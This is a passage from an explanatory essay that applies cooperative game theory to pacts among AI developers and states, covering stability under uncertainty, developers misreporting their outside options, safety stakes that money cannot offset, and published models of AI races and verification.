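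Uncertainty about what the others will do can also hold a pact together. In the three-developer example, a developer that sees a 60% chance of the others staying together would earn 4.2 on average by leaving, slightly more than the 4 it has. But it risks ending up with 3, so a cautious developer may stay. *A bizonytalan kifizetésű kooperatív játékok kockázati magja* (Kóczy, 2019) defines a core that accounts for the risk of leaving, and shows how it changes as players become more cautious. Greater uncertainty makes the robust core smaller because a coalition might gain by leaving, but it can make a risk-based core larger because the coalition might also lose.

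### Worths that only one company knows

A developer knows more than its rivals about its own models, costs and plans, and it may gain by misreporting them. Suppose each of the three developers in the example expects the other two to split up if it leaves, so each is really worth 3 alone. Developer 1 claims it could earn 5 alone. The others can keep it in the pact with the division (5, 3.5, 3.5), which is stable under both the reported and true worths. The check therefore does not detect the lie, and developer 1 receives 1 more than under the equal division.

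If developer 2 tells the same lie, the three appear to need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 and may abandon a pact that would have been stable. A developer that secretly plans to leave has the opposite incentive, to understate what it could earn elsewhere so that nobody looks for a coalition that includes it.

The companies can do some of the checking without pooling their information. Raja and Grammatico point out that a division is in the core exactly when it satisfies every player's inequalities, which are those for the coalitions that include that player. With six companies, each would have 31 coalitions to check, not counting the whole group. Raja and Grammatico also designed procedures in which agents with different estimates repeatedly average one another's proposals and adjust the result. The proposals converge to a division in the robust core if that core is non-empty and every agent follows the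 procedure. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (2023) extends sampling guarantees to agents that each have private samples.

Paying agents for results can discourage them from overstating what they can do. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (Patanè, Achir and colleagues, 2026) considers cars that rent out their unused computing power through a network operator. A car might overstate its capacity to get more tasks. But the operator divides the revenue only after the tasks are done, and a task that misses its deadline earns nothing but still uses energy, so a car that keeps overstating its capacity earns less. The operator also compares each car's declared capacity with the average it has delivered. Under the simulations' settings, a car that declares at least 20% more than that average gets no tasks.

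Patanè and colleagues prove that each realised outcome has a stable division, which is weaker than proving that one division is stable in every outcome. Their method also requires the operator to see whether each task finishes on time. AI developers could likewise tie payments to the computing power or revenue that each company contributes. But nobody observes what a company in the pact would have earned by leaving, so these payments would not stop it from exaggerating that amount. The outside auditors in the White House accord would not help, because their task is to assess safety controls.

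### Stakes that money cannot cover

All these calculations assume that payoff is transferable. This fails if leaving a pact raises the risk of a disaster and some developers would not accept the extra risk for any sum. In that case, a coalition blocks the pact only if every member prefers to leave.

A member's refusal to trade safety for gain can make a pact more stable or less stable. Suppose a and b could earn 3 more by leaving. If a refuses the added risk however much it would gain, b cannot persuade a to leave. But if a considers the pact unsafe, the others cannot keep a in it by offering a larger share.

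The closest cooperative analysis, *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023), studies competing companies that can share data. The companies cannot transfer payoffs, and each group's decision to share data affects its rivals. The paper assumes that companies leave a group only if they would be better off whatever the others do, and proves that at least one stable grouping always exists under this assumption. It also warns that this test of stability is very permissive and can accept groupings that make little economic sense.

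*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews suggestions to attract states to sign by offering a joint research laboratory or a share of the benefits from AI. These offers could replace direct payments as compensation for giving up some development, but only if a state values them enough and trusts the others to deliver them.

### Models of AI races

No published analysis appears to calculate the core of a pact among AI developers or states. Existing models mostly test whether each party would keep an agreement without outside enforcement.

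In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research advances at 60% of the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety research then gives them 6% growth without that risk. Two equally advanced firms that start level with safety research are better off keeping pace with it if racing carries a constant risk of more than 4% a year.

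Whether the firms can sustain this restraint also depends on the level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choices depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Companies would therefore need information about one another's profits and unreleased models.

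In a pact between only two firms, no smaller group can leave together. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models any number of developers, any two of whom can make a deal that raises their joint payoff. Six developers could form 15 pairs. According to the paper, having few developers makes violations easier to observe, but each deal still has a cost to set up and verify.

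*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements between states by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning an AI race. The paper argues that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, even though states could leave it suddenly, because verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead. This comparison covers only a single first defector, but two states that combined their chips and researchers might gain a lead that neither could reach alone.
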